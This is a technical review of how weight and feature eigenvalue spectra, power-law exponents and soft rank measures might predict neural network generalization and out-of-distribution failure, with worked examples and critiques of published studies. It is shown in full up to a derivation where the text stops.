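# Eigenvalue spectra of neural networks as early warnings of out-of-distribution failure

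## Eigenvalue spectra, distribution shift and kinds of warning

A neural network that performs well on data resembling its training set can fail badly when the data change. The usual way to find out is to test it on the changed data, but engineers often lack that data or its labels. Eigenvalue spectra might offer a way around this. They are lists of numbers that engineers can compute from the network's parameters or internal activity. Several research groups argue that a single number summarizing such a list, such as an exponent or a count of directions, shows how well the network will generalize. Researchers disagree on whether that number also gives warning of failure on unfamiliar data. Some of the confusion arises because they use "alpha" and "rank" for several different quantities.

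### Layers, weights and features

A neural network processes its input in layers. In the simplest kind, a layer multiplies a list of numbers x by a table of numbers W, called the weight matrix, and applies a function f to each entry of the result. For example, f can be ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output, f(Wx), is the input to the next layer. Training adjusts the entries of the weight matrices. In an image classifier, the last layer, called the readout, turns its input into one score per class.

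A layer's feature vector for an input is the list of numbers the layer produces for that input. Much of the research concentrates on the penultimate layer because the final decision is a linear function of its features, as Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*. If the layer has 512 outputs, each image becomes a point in 512-dimensional space, and a thousand images become a cloud of points.

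The covariance matrix describes the shape of that cloud. Write z_i for the feature vector of input i and z̄ for the average over N inputs. The covariance matrix is then

Σ = (1/N) Σ_i (z_i − z̄)(z_i − z̄)ᵀ

and its entry in row j and column k records how far features j and k rise and fall together. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and the eigenvalue λ is the factor of stretching. For a covariance matrix this has a concrete meaning: the eigenvectors are the perpendicular axes of the cloud, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the points along its axis. A cloud shaped like a cigar has one large eigenvalue and many small ones, whereas all the eigenvalues of a round cloud are equal.

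Singular values are the counterpart of eigenvalues for matrices that are not square, such as W itself or the feature matrix Z, which has one row per input. The squared singular values of Z are the eigenvalues of ZᵀZ. If the features are centred by subtracting their average z̄, each squared singular value equals the matching covariance eigenvalue times a constant. Eigenvalues and singular values therefore carry the same information, but a formula gives different answers depending on which it uses.

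The discussion below uses two spectra. The weight spectrum is the set of eigenvalues of WᵀW for one layer's weight matrix W. Computing it requires the model file but no data. The feature spectrum is the set of eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of a layer's activations over a chosen set of inputs. Computing it requires no labels, but the result depends on the inputs. Sharp and blurred photographs can give different feature spectra in the same layer, while the weight spectrum stays the same unless the network is trained further.

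### Two exponents with one name

Both kinds of spectrum often decay roughly as a power law, with a few large eigenvalues and many small ones. Two lines of research each fit an exponent to this decay and call it α.

Martin and Mahoney's theory of heavy-tailed self-regularization holds that good training leaves power-law tails in weight spectra. The theory fits ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(−α) to the tail of a histogram of the eigenvalues of WᵀW, where ρ(λ) is the density of eigenvalues near λ and α is the density exponent. *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) applies the fit only within a bounded range of eigenvalues. A smaller α means a heavier tail, and *SETOL* (2025), a later version of the theory, treats α = 2 as a critical value.

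α-ReQ scores features without labels by fitting a power law, λ_i ∝ i^(−a), to the eigenvalues of the feature covariance, where λ_i is the i-th largest eigenvalue. The papers write the decay exponent as α, but here it is a, to distinguish it from the method's name. *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (2022) suggests that a small exponent indicates a dense code, which spreads variance over many directions, and a large one a sparse code. In practice, a is estimated from the slope of a straight line fitted to the spectrum on logarithmic axes. In *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026) caution that this slope can depend on which eigenvalues are included in the fit. They left out the first nine and the last tenth of the eigenvalues for every model.

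For a single spectrum each exponent determines the other. Suppose λ_i = A·i^(−a). An eigenvalue is larger than some value λ when its position i is smaller than (A/λ)^(1/a), so the number of eigenvalues above λ is

n(λ) = A^(1/a) · λ^(−1/a).

The density is the rate at which this count falls as λ rises, which is minus the derivative:

−dn/dλ = (1/a) · A^(1/a) · λ^(−1 − 1/a).

Only the power of λ matters here, and it gives

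density exponent = 1 + 1/(decay exponent).

A decay exponent of 1 therefore gives a density exponent of 2. For example, if the nth largest eigenvalue is 100/n, ten eigenvalues are at least 10 and a hundred are at least 1. The number of eigenvalues that are at least λ is proportional to 1/λ, so their density is proportional to 1/λ². *Zipf's Law Leads to Heaps' Law* (2010) obtains the same relation by counting the items between neighbouring ranks, and *Quasi-universal scaling in mouse-brain neuronal activity stems from edge-of-instability critical dynamics* (2021) derives it for the covariance matrix of recorded neurons.

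The density exponent falls as the decay exponent a rises. A steep decay of a = 2 corresponds to a density exponent of 1.5, and a shallow decay of a = 0.5 corresponds to a density exponent of 3. In the literature on weights, "a small alpha" therefore means a spectrum with a few dominant eigenvalues, while in the literature on features it means a nearly even spectrum.

The conversion assumes an ideal power law with a very large number of eigenvalues. *The distinct flavors of Zipf's law* (2019) notes that many authors have argued or merely assumed that the two forms are equivalent, and it describes fitting power-law tails as delicate. In the mouse-brain study, for example, a lognormal curve described the density of eigenvalues as well as a power law did in all 16 brain regions, so a fitted exponent does not prove that the eigenvalues follow a power law.

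A more serious mistake would be to use the formula to predict one spectrum from the other, for example by converting a weight matrix's density exponent of 3 to 0.5 and expecting the eigenvalues of the layer's feature covariance to decay at that rate. The formula relates two descriptions of the same list of eigenvalues, but WᵀW and the feature covariance have different lists. Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026) give a counterexample in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*. They multiplied data with a power-law covariance by a matrix of independent Gaussian random numbers, then applied a polynomial to each entry of the result. The random matrix is untrained and its spectrum has no heavy tail, yet the eigenvalues of the feature covariance decay with the same exponent as those of the original data, apart from logarithmic factors.

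The proof covers Gaussian data and polynomial functions, but simulations with ReLU and with the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset gave similar results. The decay exponent was 1.35 for the CIFAR-10 images themselves and 1.40, 1.46 and 1.53 for the last layers of three trained networks. The power law in those features was therefore mostly present in the images already, though training shifted the exponent somewhat.

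### Counting directions

Other summaries measure how many directions a cloud of features occupies, without using a power law. The strict count is the rank, the number of non-zero eigenvalues, but it is too rigid to be useful because, as Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) observe in *RankMe*, round-off error alone could change it dramatically. Researchers have therefore proposed softer counts, at least four of which appear in this literature.

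The effective rank is exp(H), where H = −Σ q_i ln q_i is the entropy of the eigenvalue shares q_i = λ_i/Σλ. If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is exactly k. The idea goes back to 2007, when Roy and Vetterli proved in *The Effective Rank* that such a count always lies between 1 and the strict rank. Their formula used singular values, as does RankMe, which Garrido and colleagues compute from the feature matrix with shares p_i = σ_i/Σσ (plus a tiny constant for numerical stability). "Effective rank" now often means the version with covariance eigenvalues, and the sections below use it that way.

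The participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², also equals k for k equal eigenvalues. The stable rank of a matrix is its squared Frobenius norm (the sum of its squared singular values) divided by its largest squared singular value. Arputharaj and colleagues show that this equals Σλ/λ_max for centred features.

If centred features have variance 4 along one direction and 1 along each of four others, the total variance is 8, with one eigenvalue share of 1/2 and four of 1/8. The entropy of these shares is 2 ln 2, so the effective rank is 4. RankMe uses the singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues (2, 1, 1, 1, 1). This gives one share of 1/3 and four of 1/6, and a RankMe of about 4.76. The participation ratio is 64/20 = 3.2, and the stable rank is 8/4 = 2. The table adds a second spectrum with the same total and the same largest eigenvalue.

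| Count | Formula for centred features | Spectrum (4, 1, 1, 1, 1) | Spectrum (4, 2, 2, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rank | number of λ above zero | 5 | 3 |
| RankMe | exp of entropy of σ/Σσ | 4.76 | 2.96 |
| Effective rank | exp of entropy of λ/Σλ | 4.00 | 2.83 |
| Participation ratio | (Σλ)²/Σλ² | 3.20 | 2.67 |
| Stable rank | Σλ/λ_max | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The same cloud can thus have a "rank" anywhere from 2 to 5, depending on the measure. The stable rank is the same across the columns because it depends only on the size of the top eigenvalue relative to the total. *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) reports both stable rank and effective rank because stable rank responds to the dominance of a single direction and effective rank to the spread over all directions. The participation ratio squares the eigenvalues, which gives the large ones more weight, while the entropy in the effective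 rank responds more to the tail, as *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) notes.

The names don't reliably identify the quantities either. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) uses "effective rank" for the participation ratio, while Paquette and colleagues use it for the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue, which is the stable rank in the table. Rudelson and Vershynin call the stable rank the "numerical rank" in *Sampling from large matrices*. Applying the definition in *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) also requires knowing which matrix to use. The stable rank of the feature matrix in the example is 2, but applying the same formula to the covariance matrix gives 20/16, or 1.25.

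On real networks, these measures can differ greatly. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, measured a middle layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model with 1,024 features per layer, before any further training. One direction carried 99.5% of the variance. The effective rank was 1.06, while RankMe was about 120. Most of this difference comes from the square root in RankMe, which shrinks the lead of a dominant direction so that the many weak ones still count. The effective rank of that layer could not be used to detect collapse, because it is already near its minimum of 1 in a healthy model. Rescaling every feature vector to the same length raised the effective rank to 309.

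RankMe can also mislead because its original form doesn't subtract the average feature vector, so a large average looks like an additional strong direction. Suppose the average in the worked example points along the leading axis and has a squared length of 12. The uncentred spectrum is then (16, 1, 1, 1, 1), and RankMe drops from 4.76 to 4.0 although the shape of the cloud is the same. Sample size also affects measured dimension. In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) found that under simple assumptions the reciprocal of the measured participation ratio is roughly 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ, for P inputs, Q neurons and a true value of γ. With a hundred inputs and a very large number of neurons, a true value of 100 is measured as about 50. Two teams can therefore report different dimensions for the same network just because they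 used different numbers of images. Chun and colleagues offer an estimator that corrects for this.

The counts can still be useful, but a value can be interpreted only if its formula, matrix and sample are known. Comparisons are safest between closely related networks. Garrido and colleagues restrict RankMe to comparing runs of the same training method.

### Ways in which data can change

Data are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training data, in the same proportions, and out-of-distribution otherwise. Out-of-distribution cases can have little in common, so a number that predicts failure in one may not predict it in another.

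Under corruption shift, the inputs are degraded or altered while the classes stay the same. The standard example is ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) lists them in four groups: noise, blur, weather effects such as snow and fog, and digital damage such as JPEG compression. A photograph of a dog with artificial fog added still belongs to the same class, so the network's original readout still applies.

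Under class shift, the new task has classes that were absent from training. Chou and colleagues trained networks on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and evaluated them on the hundred other classes of CIFAR-100. The original readout cannot classify the new images because it has no output for classes such as apple or tractor. They therefore used a linear probe, which means they froze the network, passed labelled images of the new classes through it, and trained a new linear classifier on the resulting feature vectors. If the classifier does well, the network's features already separate the new classes well enough for flat boundaries to tell them apart.

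Alain and Bengio introduced these probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to study what each layer contributes, and found that linear separability rose steadily with depth. In work on class shift, "failure" usually means low probe accuracy. Probe accuracy measures how reusable the features are, which is quite different from whether a deployed classifier gives wrong answers.

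A spurious cue is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no necessary connection to it. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes the Waterbirds dataset, in which most training pictures of waterbirds have water in the background and most pictures of landbirds have land. A network that relies on the background can score well on these pictures but fails on a waterbird in a forest. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) defines spurious cues formally by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. Given the class, only the spurious part's distribution differs between training and test.

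This shift is hard to detect from ordinary accuracy because the cue works just as well on in-distribution test data. It can also be present in what looks like only a change of location. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) gives an example in which the training images of tissue come from three hospitals and the test images from a fourth. Artefacts of one laboratory's slide staining may have served as cues.

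### What counts as a warning

The term "early warning" can refer to any of three uses of a spectrum, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

A forecast is made before deployment, when a developer has one or more trained networks and wants to know how they will perform on data that nobody has collected yet. Chou and colleagues use the term "marker", by analogy with blood pressure or cholesterol in medicine, for a function that turns a network's parameters and an in-distribution dataset into one number. A summary of the weight spectrum is a marker that does not need the dataset. In-distribution accuracy is also a marker, and it is the natural baseline because most developers already measure it. When labels are available, a spectrum is useful only if it predicts out-of-distribution results better than accuracy does, or improves the prediction when combined with it. Without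 labels, accuracy cannot be measured, so a spectrum can be useful without outperforming it. Garrido and colleagues set out to solve this problem of selecting models without labels.

An alarm comes during training, or while a developer updates a finished model with new data. The developer computes the same number repeatedly for one network, and a change in it is supposed to reveal damage. The baseline is held-out loss, the average error on a fixed set of examples not used in training. Wang points out that for language models this baseline takes little compute and needs no labels, since the next word of any text serves as the correct answer. An alarm that goes off at the same time as the loss may help with diagnosis, but to be early it must go off before the same damage appears in the loss. The interval between the two is its lead time. An alarm must also stay silent on healthy runs, which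 drift and differ from one another. Even a strong correlation across a hundred finished networks does not show whether an alarm meets either requirement.

A flag warns about a single input while the network is in use, so that the system can either accept the network's answer or pass the case to a person. The simple baseline is output confidence, the probability that the network assigns to its top class. Chou and colleagues average this confidence, and related scores from the literature on detecting unusual inputs, over in-distribution data to produce markers, but confidence was originally used case by case. Spectral summaries are poorly suited to flagging single inputs because the weight spectrum is the same for every input and a feature spectrum describes a set of inputs. A detector can still check whether a new feature vector lies far out along an axis where the training features hardly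 vary. This check requires the eigenvectors as well as the eigenvalues, and neither an exponent nor a soft rank retains the eigenvectors.

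## The case for reading model quality from weight spectra

People who download a network often get neither its training data nor a test set. *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (Martin, Peng and Mahoney, 2021) argues, based on heavy-tailed self-regularization (HT-SR), that they can still judge the network from its weight spectra. The main studies supporting this argument measured accuracy on familiar data or standard benchmarks, so they provide only indirect evidence about distribution shift.

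### From random weights to heavy tails

Before training, engineers fill each weight matrix with random numbers, and random matrix theory predicts the spectrum of such a matrix. Suppose W has N rows and M columns, with N at least as large as M, and its entries are independent Gaussian numbers with variance σ². If the matrix is large, the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N follow the Marchenko-Pastur law. With Q = N/M, their density is

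ρ(λ) = Q/(2πσ²) · √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / λ

between the limits λ± = σ²(1 ± 1/√Q)², and zero elsewhere. Dividing by N changes the scale of the eigenvalues but not the shape of the spectrum. When σ = 1 and the matrix has four times as many rows as columns, all the eigenvalues lie between 0.25 and 2.25.

The largest eigenvalue of a random matrix stays close to the upper limit. In *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, Martin and Mahoney (2018) calculate that chance would move it by no more than about 0.02 in layers of the size they studied. An eigenvalue well above the limit is therefore strong evidence that the matrix has acquired structure in training. They treat a trained matrix as random noise plus a learned signal, and sort weight spectra into "5+1 phases" by the strength of that signal.

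| Phase | Weight spectrum | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Random-like | The Marchenko-Pastur law fits throughout | The signal is too weak to see |
| Bleeding-out | A few eigenvalues lie just above the limit | The signal starts to emerge |
| Bulk+spikes | A few eigenvalues lie far above a random bulk | Signal and noise are separate |
| Bulk-decay | The edge of the bulk blurs into a tail | Signal and noise start to merge |
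| Heavy-tailed | A power law fits and no edge is visible | Correlations exist at every scale |
| Rank collapse | Many eigenvalues are zero or nearly so | Regularization was too strong |

Rank collapse is the "+1", a pathological state outside the main sequence. A network can work well on an easy task without reaching the heavy-tailed phase. Martin and Mahoney retrained LeNet5, a 1990s network for reading handwritten digits, to a test accuracy of 99.25%, and its largest layer had a random bulk with a few spikes. But in AlexNet, a larger image classifier from 2012, the Marchenko-Pastur law fitted none of the three layers they examined. They then fitted power laws to 24 layers of ImageNet classifiers and 82 layers of language models, and more than 80% of the density exponents lay between 2 and 4.

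A controlled experiment gives better evidence than this catalogue. Martin and Mahoney repeatedly trained a small version of AlexNet on CIFAR-10, changing only the batch size, the number of examples used for each weight update. As they reduced it from 500 to 2, the spectra changed from random-like to heavy-tailed and test accuracy rose. However, the smaller batches might have caused both changes without the heavier tails themselves improving accuracy.

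HT-SR explains the power law by analogy with physics. If a layer learned only a few isolated patterns, its spectrum would have a few spikes. But images and text contain patterns of many sizes, from neighbouring pixels to whole objects, and according to HT-SR a well-trained layer captures correlations across all of them. Its eigenvalues then spread out with no gap between signal and noise. Physicists often model strongly correlated systems with random matrices whose entries come from a heavy-tailed distribution. If the density of the entries falls as 1/x^(1+μ), with μ between 0 and 2, the density of the eigenvalues falls as a power law with exponent 1 + μ/2.

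Martin and Mahoney use a heavy-tailed random matrix as a stand-in for a matrix with strong correlations. They do not claim that the individual weights of a trained network have a heavy-tailed distribution. The theory also does not depend on a known mechanism. Martin and colleagues mention several candidates, including random noise in the training algorithm, and accept that no single one may explain every case.

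### How the exponent is fitted

Only the tail of a weight spectrum follows a power law, so the fit depends on where the tail starts. WeightWatcher, an open-source tool that implements HT-SR, chooses the start automatically. The procedure for one layer is as follows.

1. Compute the eigenvalues of WᵀW. A convolutional layer, which slides a small filter of k × k pixels across an image, yields k² matrices, and the 2021 study analysed each one separately.
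2. Choose a trial value λ_min for the start of the tail and set aside all smaller eigenvalues. The largest eigenvalue marks the end of the tail.
3. Find the exponent under which the remaining eigenvalues are most probable. This is the maximum likelihood estimate. For n eigenvalues and a power law with no upper end, it is α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λ_i/λ_min).
4. Compute the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. This is the largest gap between the actual share of eigenvalues below any given value and the share that the fitted law implies.
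5. Repeat with other trial values and keep the one with the smallest distance.

The formula in step 3 shows why a small exponent means a heavy tail. If the average of ln(λ_i/λ_min) is 0.5, α is 3. If the eigenvalues extend further above λ_min and the average is 1, α is 2. A simple average of α over the layers gives one number for the whole network.

Proponents consider exponents between about 2 and 6 healthy and expect the best layers to lie near 2. Martin and colleagues take a value far above 6 as a sign that the layer has learned too little for its size or that a power law doesn't describe it. *SETOL* places the boundary between generalization and overfitting at 2. Both ends of the range are imprecise. The estimator works well only for exponents between about 2 and 4, so a fitted value of 7 indicates little more than that the exponent is large. At the lower end, Martin and Mahoney in 2018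 measured exponents between 1.95 and 1.98 in layers of three popular image classifiers from the VGG series. They also compared the power law with exponential and lognormal curves and found that a power law, sometimes with an exponential cut-off, always fitted best, though other researchers dispute such fits.

The exponent ignores the size of the weights. Doubling every weight in a layer multiplies all the eigenvalues by four and leaves α unchanged. Martin and colleagues therefore also use a scale-weighted version for a network with L layers,

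α̂ = (1/L) Σ_l α_l · log λ_max,l

where λ_max,l is the largest eigenvalue of layer l. A close relative, the log α-norm, replaces each term with the logarithm of Σ_i λ_i^α. The theory predicts that better networks have smaller values of all three measures.

### Tests on published models

Martin and colleagues tested these measures on hundreds of networks that others had trained and published. They computed each measure from the weights and compared it with the test accuracy the developers had reported, which was in-distribution and mostly on ImageNet. The main alternatives were two measures of weight size, the Frobenius norm (the sum of the eigenvalues) and the spectral norm (the largest eigenvalue), both averaged over layers on a logarithmic scale. The table gives R², the share of the variation in test error that a straight line accounts for, in four series of image classifiers.

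| Series | Networks | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm | α̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The correlations are high, but three of the series are very small, and their members differ mainly in depth. If accuracy improves with depth, any quantity that changes steadily with depth will rank the networks correctly. Every measure in the study ranked the five ResNets perfectly. The 19 networks of ResNet-1K are a harder test, and α̂ clearly outperforms the norms on them. In the VGG and DenseNet series, the largest eigenvalue alone did slightly better than α̂, and it requires no power-law fit.

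The study also reports a broader comparison across 17 architectures, which somewhat favours the power-law measures. The comparison covers 108 of more than 400 networks, because Martin and colleagues kept only architectures with at least five networks and a positive correlation between measure and test error. This excludes architectures where the measure fell as test error rose, so the comparison can't show how often that happens.

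Martin and colleagues' most interesting case for a safety evaluator compares two OpenAI language models with the same architecture. The original GPT was trained on a deficient dataset, and GPT2-small on a larger and better one. Many of GPT's layers had unusually large exponents, some as high as 12, while all of GPT2-small's were at most 6. The average exponent therefore identified the weaker model. The scale-weighted α̂, which should also be smaller for a better model, ranked the two in the wrong order, with 7.01 for GPT and 9.62 for GPT2-small. They trace this error to abnormally small weights in some of GPT's layers, which they call "scale collapse". They recommend inspecting exponent and scale separately, but a user has to know when to distrust the combined number. The comparison also rests on a single pair of models. Among the larger versions of GPT2, the average exponent barely moved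 as size increased, from 3.82 to 3.97 to 3.81.

Other work supports the broader idea that a network's accuracy can be predicted from its weights. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) predicted the accuracy of 120,000 small image classifiers from simple statistics of their weights, with an R² above 0.98. Their predictors had to be trained on networks of known accuracy, whereas HT-SR uses a fixed rule. Still, their success with simple statistics makes it less clear that the power law is essential. They again predicted accuracy on the task each network had learned.

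### A trend that reverses

Martin and Mahoney, who helped develop the theory, reported an instructive complication in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (2021). They analysed image classifiers from a public competition on predicting generalization, 96 trained on CIFAR-10 and 54 on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The organizers had grouped the networks by depth, and those within a group differed only in training settings such as batch size and, in some cases, in layer width. This makes the contest a cleaner test than a comparison of published models.

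In every group, the average exponent fell as test accuracy rose, as HT-SR predicts. But when Martin and Mahoney pooled the SVHN groups, the exponent rose with accuracy. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups reverses when the groups are combined. For example, suppose two shallow networks have exponents of 3.0 and 3.2 and accuracies of 80% and 78%, while two deep ones have exponents of 4.0 and 4.2 and accuracies of 90% and 88%. At each depth, the more accurate network has the smaller exponent, but the deep networks have both higher accuracies and larger exponents than the shallow ones.

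The strength of the trend within groups varied. Kendall's τ compares the order of every pair of networks on two measures, and is −1 if the orders always disagree and 0 if they are unrelated. The τ between exponent and accuracy averaged −0.41 in the CIFAR-10 groups and −0.63 in the SVHN groups, but ranged from −0.10 to −0.87. The largest eigenvalue, in contrast, tended to be larger in better networks within groups, although the classical theory of norms would suggest the reverse.

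Martin and Mahoney conclude that exponents track fine differences in training, that norms track large differences in architecture, and that α̂ succeeds because it combines the two. Their results support this only in part. In the SVHN networks, α̂ removes the paradox and has an average τ of −0.53 within groups. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the average is 0.11, and in one group τ is 0.70, meaning that networks in that group with larger α̂ tended to be better. This failure may be because many of the CIFAR-10 networks were overtrained, but a warning sign needs to work on badly trained networks too.

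An exponent of 3.5 may be good for one architecture and poor for another, which limits what anyone can infer from a single model file. A developer who compares several training runs of one design can therefore use the exponent with more confidence than an outside evaluator who has one unfamiliar network.

### Language models

Yang, Theisen and colleagues (2022) extended the tests to language in *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics*, and published a shorter conference version in 2023. They trained 360 transformers, the standard architecture for language models, on the translation dataset WMT14, varying the amount of data, model size and training settings. They added 51 published models from eight families, including BERT and GPT2, and compared 28 measures.

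Yang and colleagues predicted test performance directly, as measured by scores such as BLEU, which rates a translation by its overlap with human ones. This was an improvement on much earlier work, which had tried to predict the generalization gap, the difference between test error and training error. A model with a smaller gap can still have a higher test error. For example, a model with a training error of 10% and a gap of 5 points has a test error of 15%, while one with a training error of 2% and a gap of 8 points has a test error of 10%. The distinction matters for language models because they rarely fit their training data perfectly. Yang and colleagues found that several well-known measures that require data predicted the gap well but not the test error. They also found that measures of the shape of the weight spectrum consistently did better than measures of weight size.

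Yang and colleagues also tried the density λ^(−β)·e^(−cλ), in which an exponential factor cuts off the tail, because a pure power law often fit the spectra of poorly trained models badly. The new fit was more robust for these models. They do not expect a measure that uses no data to work for every model, and they limit their claim to comparisons within certain classes, such as one model at different stages of training. As in the vision studies, they measured performance on the tasks' test sets, not how much performance drops when the data change.

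### Attempts to derive the rule

Until recently, HT-SR was largely a set of observed regularities with a physical analogy behind them. *SETOL* tries to derive them from the statistical mechanics of learning. It starts from a classic model in which a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher", extends this from vectors to weight matrices, and obtains a formula for how much one layer contributes to generalization. The theory is semi-empirical because the user must plug the measured spectrum into the formula. The derivation also yields another condition for ideal learning, based on the renormalization group, a physics technique that simplifies a system by removing its weakly correlated parts.

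*SETOL* (Martin and Hinrichs) tests its assumptions on a small three-layer network and reports that the new condition and the exponent α agree well there and in large published models. This agreement shows that the two measures are consistent with each other, but not that they can forecast failure. The out-of-distribution success the paper mentions is in quantum chemistry, where semi-empirical formulas worked for molecules outside the data used to fit them. That result offers some hope for neural networks but was not measured on them.

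Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026) take a Bayesian approach in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*. They treat the last layer's weights as random draws from a Gaussian distribution, applied to the features that the network computes for its training inputs. The marginal likelihood measures how well these random last layers fit the training labels on average. Its negative logarithm is the Bayes free energy, and a low value means that the features suit the task.

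Computing this normally requires the training data. Let Φ be the matrix of training features and Y the matrix of labels. If the trained last layer W is the smallest set of weights that reproduces the labels exactly, then W = Φ⁺Y, where Φ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of Φ, and

WᵀW = Yᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁺Y.

The right-hand side is the combination of features and labels that the free energy depends on. The spectrum of W can therefore replace the data, apart from terms that are the same for all models trained on one dataset. For m outputs, the free energy becomes

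F(W) = (r/2m)·Tr(WᵀW) − (1/2m)·log det(WᵀW) + ½·log(2π/r)

where r sets how strongly the Gaussian distribution favours small weights. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, and the log determinant is the sum of their logarithms. With r = m/Tr(WᵀW), the value that minimizes F, the formula reduces to a constant plus half the logarithm of the arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues divided by their geometric mean. For the eigenvalues 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the means are 1.6 and about 1.32, which adds about 0.10 to the constant. Five equal eigenvalues add nothing.

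The free energy is thus lowest for a flat spectrum, which seems to contradict HT-SR. To connect the two, Wilson and colleagues use the high-temperature Marchenko-Pastur distribution, which Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney proposed in 2025. It generalizes the Marchenko-Pastur law with two parameters, κ and β, and can produce heavy-tailed spectra even when the individual weights are not heavy-tailed. Its far tail includes a factor e^(−βλ), so it has an exponential cut-off. Wilson and colleagues call the ratio κ/β heaviness and prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the free energy has a single best value of this ratio. At that ratio, raising κ and β together lowers the free energy further, and the distribution approaches the ordinary Marchenko-Pastur law.

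Random weights cannot fit a complex training set, so a trained network's weights cannot be fully random. The theory therefore supports an optimal heaviness for the spectrum's tail, unlike the older rule that a smaller exponent is better.

The derivation assumes squared-error loss, an exact fit to the training labels and more features than outputs. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that large language models usually don't fit their training labels exactly. When there are more outputs than features, they use a variant based on WWᵀ, which strictly speaking cannot compare models with different numbers of features. The measured correlations therefore matter more than the proof. These are rank correlations, and negative values are the desired result because low free energy should accompany high accuracy.

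| Models | Test | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers from the torchvision library | ImageNet | −0.71 |
| Six Pythia language models | LAMBADA | −0.66 |
| Six Qwen3.5 language models | MMLU-Pro | −0.77 |

The figure for image classifiers leaves out vision transformers and networks that use dropout (randomly switching off features during training) just before the last layer. The method failed for both. The two language model families have six models each, which is too few for a firm conclusion. A random ordering would produce a correlation at least as strong, in either direction, about one time in ten for Qwen3.5 and one in six for Pythia.

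The same study seriously challenges the older measures, because it found that a change in training practice was enough to break the relationship between α̂ and accuracy. On the ResNet weights that Martin and colleagues had used, α̂ still ranked the models perfectly, with a correlation of −1.00. On the improved weights that torchvision offered in May 2026, the correlation for the ResNet series was only −0.20. Across all the image classifiers in the table, it was +0.53, so a larger α̂ now accompanied better accuracy. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the newer weights are in some sense over-regularized because developers have tuned them so finely.

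The free energy is also hard to use for tracking one network through training. For ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it correlated with test error at 0.927 and 0.984, but only after Wilson and colleagues had set r from the epoch with the lowest test error. A developer without test data could not have chosen that value, and recomputing r from the weights at each epoch gave a poor correlation. In the largest Pythia model, the free energy of the query-key matrices, which govern how much each earlier word influences a later one, moved in the wrong direction in most layers.

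The ImageNet result concerns in-distribution accuracy. The two language benchmarks are closer to a test under shift because they differ from ordinary held-out training text. LAMBADA requires predicting the last word of a passage, and MMLU-Pro consists of exam-style questions. But a more capable model tends to do better on both familiar and unfamiliar text, so these correlations may reflect general ability rather than robustness to shift. To separate the two, researchers would need to find models that perform equally well on familiar data but differently on changed data, then check whether the free energy or the exponent can distinguish them.

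## The case for reading transfer from the decay of feature spectra

Researchers have mostly used weight spectra to predict accuracy on familiar data. Between 2019 and 2023, several groups studying feature spectra had the more ambitious aim of predicting transfer, which is how well a network's features work on datasets or tasks it did not train on. Their main idea, which came from neuroscience, was that good features have a decay exponent *a* close to 1.

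### The mouse visual cortex

For *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019), Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues recorded about 10,000 neurons in awake mice as they viewed 2,800 ImageNet photographs. Treating each neuron as a feature, they found that the nth eigenvalue of the covariance matrix fell roughly as 1/n. Photographs also have power-law spectra, so the team whitened the images to remove that structure and test whether the neurons had simply inherited the pattern. The 1/n decay persisted.

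They explained the exponent as a compromise. A flat spectrum lets a population of neurons carry the most information because variance is spread equally across directions, while a steep one makes the response less sensitive to small changes in the image. They proved that if the response is a smooth function of a stimulus that varies in d dimensions, its eigenvalues must decay faster than n^(−(1 + 2/d)). Natural images vary in very many dimensions, so the limit is close to 1/n. On this account, the mouse cortex has about the flattest spectrum a smooth code can have.

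A simple case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose the stimulus is an angle θ, such as the tilt of a line, and the neurons respond with waves cos nθ and sin nθ for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the nth pair has amplitude n^(−a/2), its variance falls as n^(−a). A small change in θ changes the nth wave in proportion to n times its amplitude, so the squared sensitivity of the whole population is

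S = Σ n² · n^(−a) = Σ n^(2−a).

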